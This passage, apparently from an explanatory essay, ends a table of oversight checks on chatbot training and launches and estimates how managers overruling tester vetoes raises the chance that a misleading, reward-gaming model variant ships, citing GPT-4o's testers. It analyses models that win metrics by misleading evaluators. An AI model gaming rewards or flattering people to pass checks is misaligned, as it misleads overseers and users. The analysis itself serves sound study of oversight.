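| Judge filtering simulated chats | Training data | Up to 2.8 nats per round | High at first, lower as the chatbot adapted | The researchers |
| Meta's added rewards | Measure | Best of four at each step of training | Partial, since each reward had its own prompts | The developers, through the weights |
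| GPT-4o's testers | Winner | Unknown, mostly in training | High | Managers, who did |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's launch review | Winner | Unknown | Apparently high | OpenAI's leaders, who upheld it |

The most independent checks were sometimes less effective than others. OpenAI later wrote that GPT-4o's testers had picked up on "a blind spot in our other evals and metrics". But at the invented rates used earlier, blocking every update that made testers uneasy would divide the odds of a bad launch by only 2.7. In practice, managers overruled the testers, so the odds didn't fall at all.

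Overruling even a few vetoes weakens the protection considerably. With 1,000 variants, the chance that the 90% veto lets a misleading winner through rises from 8% to about 15% if managers overrule one veto in ten at random, and to about 34% if they overrule half. These figures are probably too optimistic, because managers have most reason to overrule a veto when the blocked variant has won by a wide margin, and in this model those variants are the most likely to mislead.
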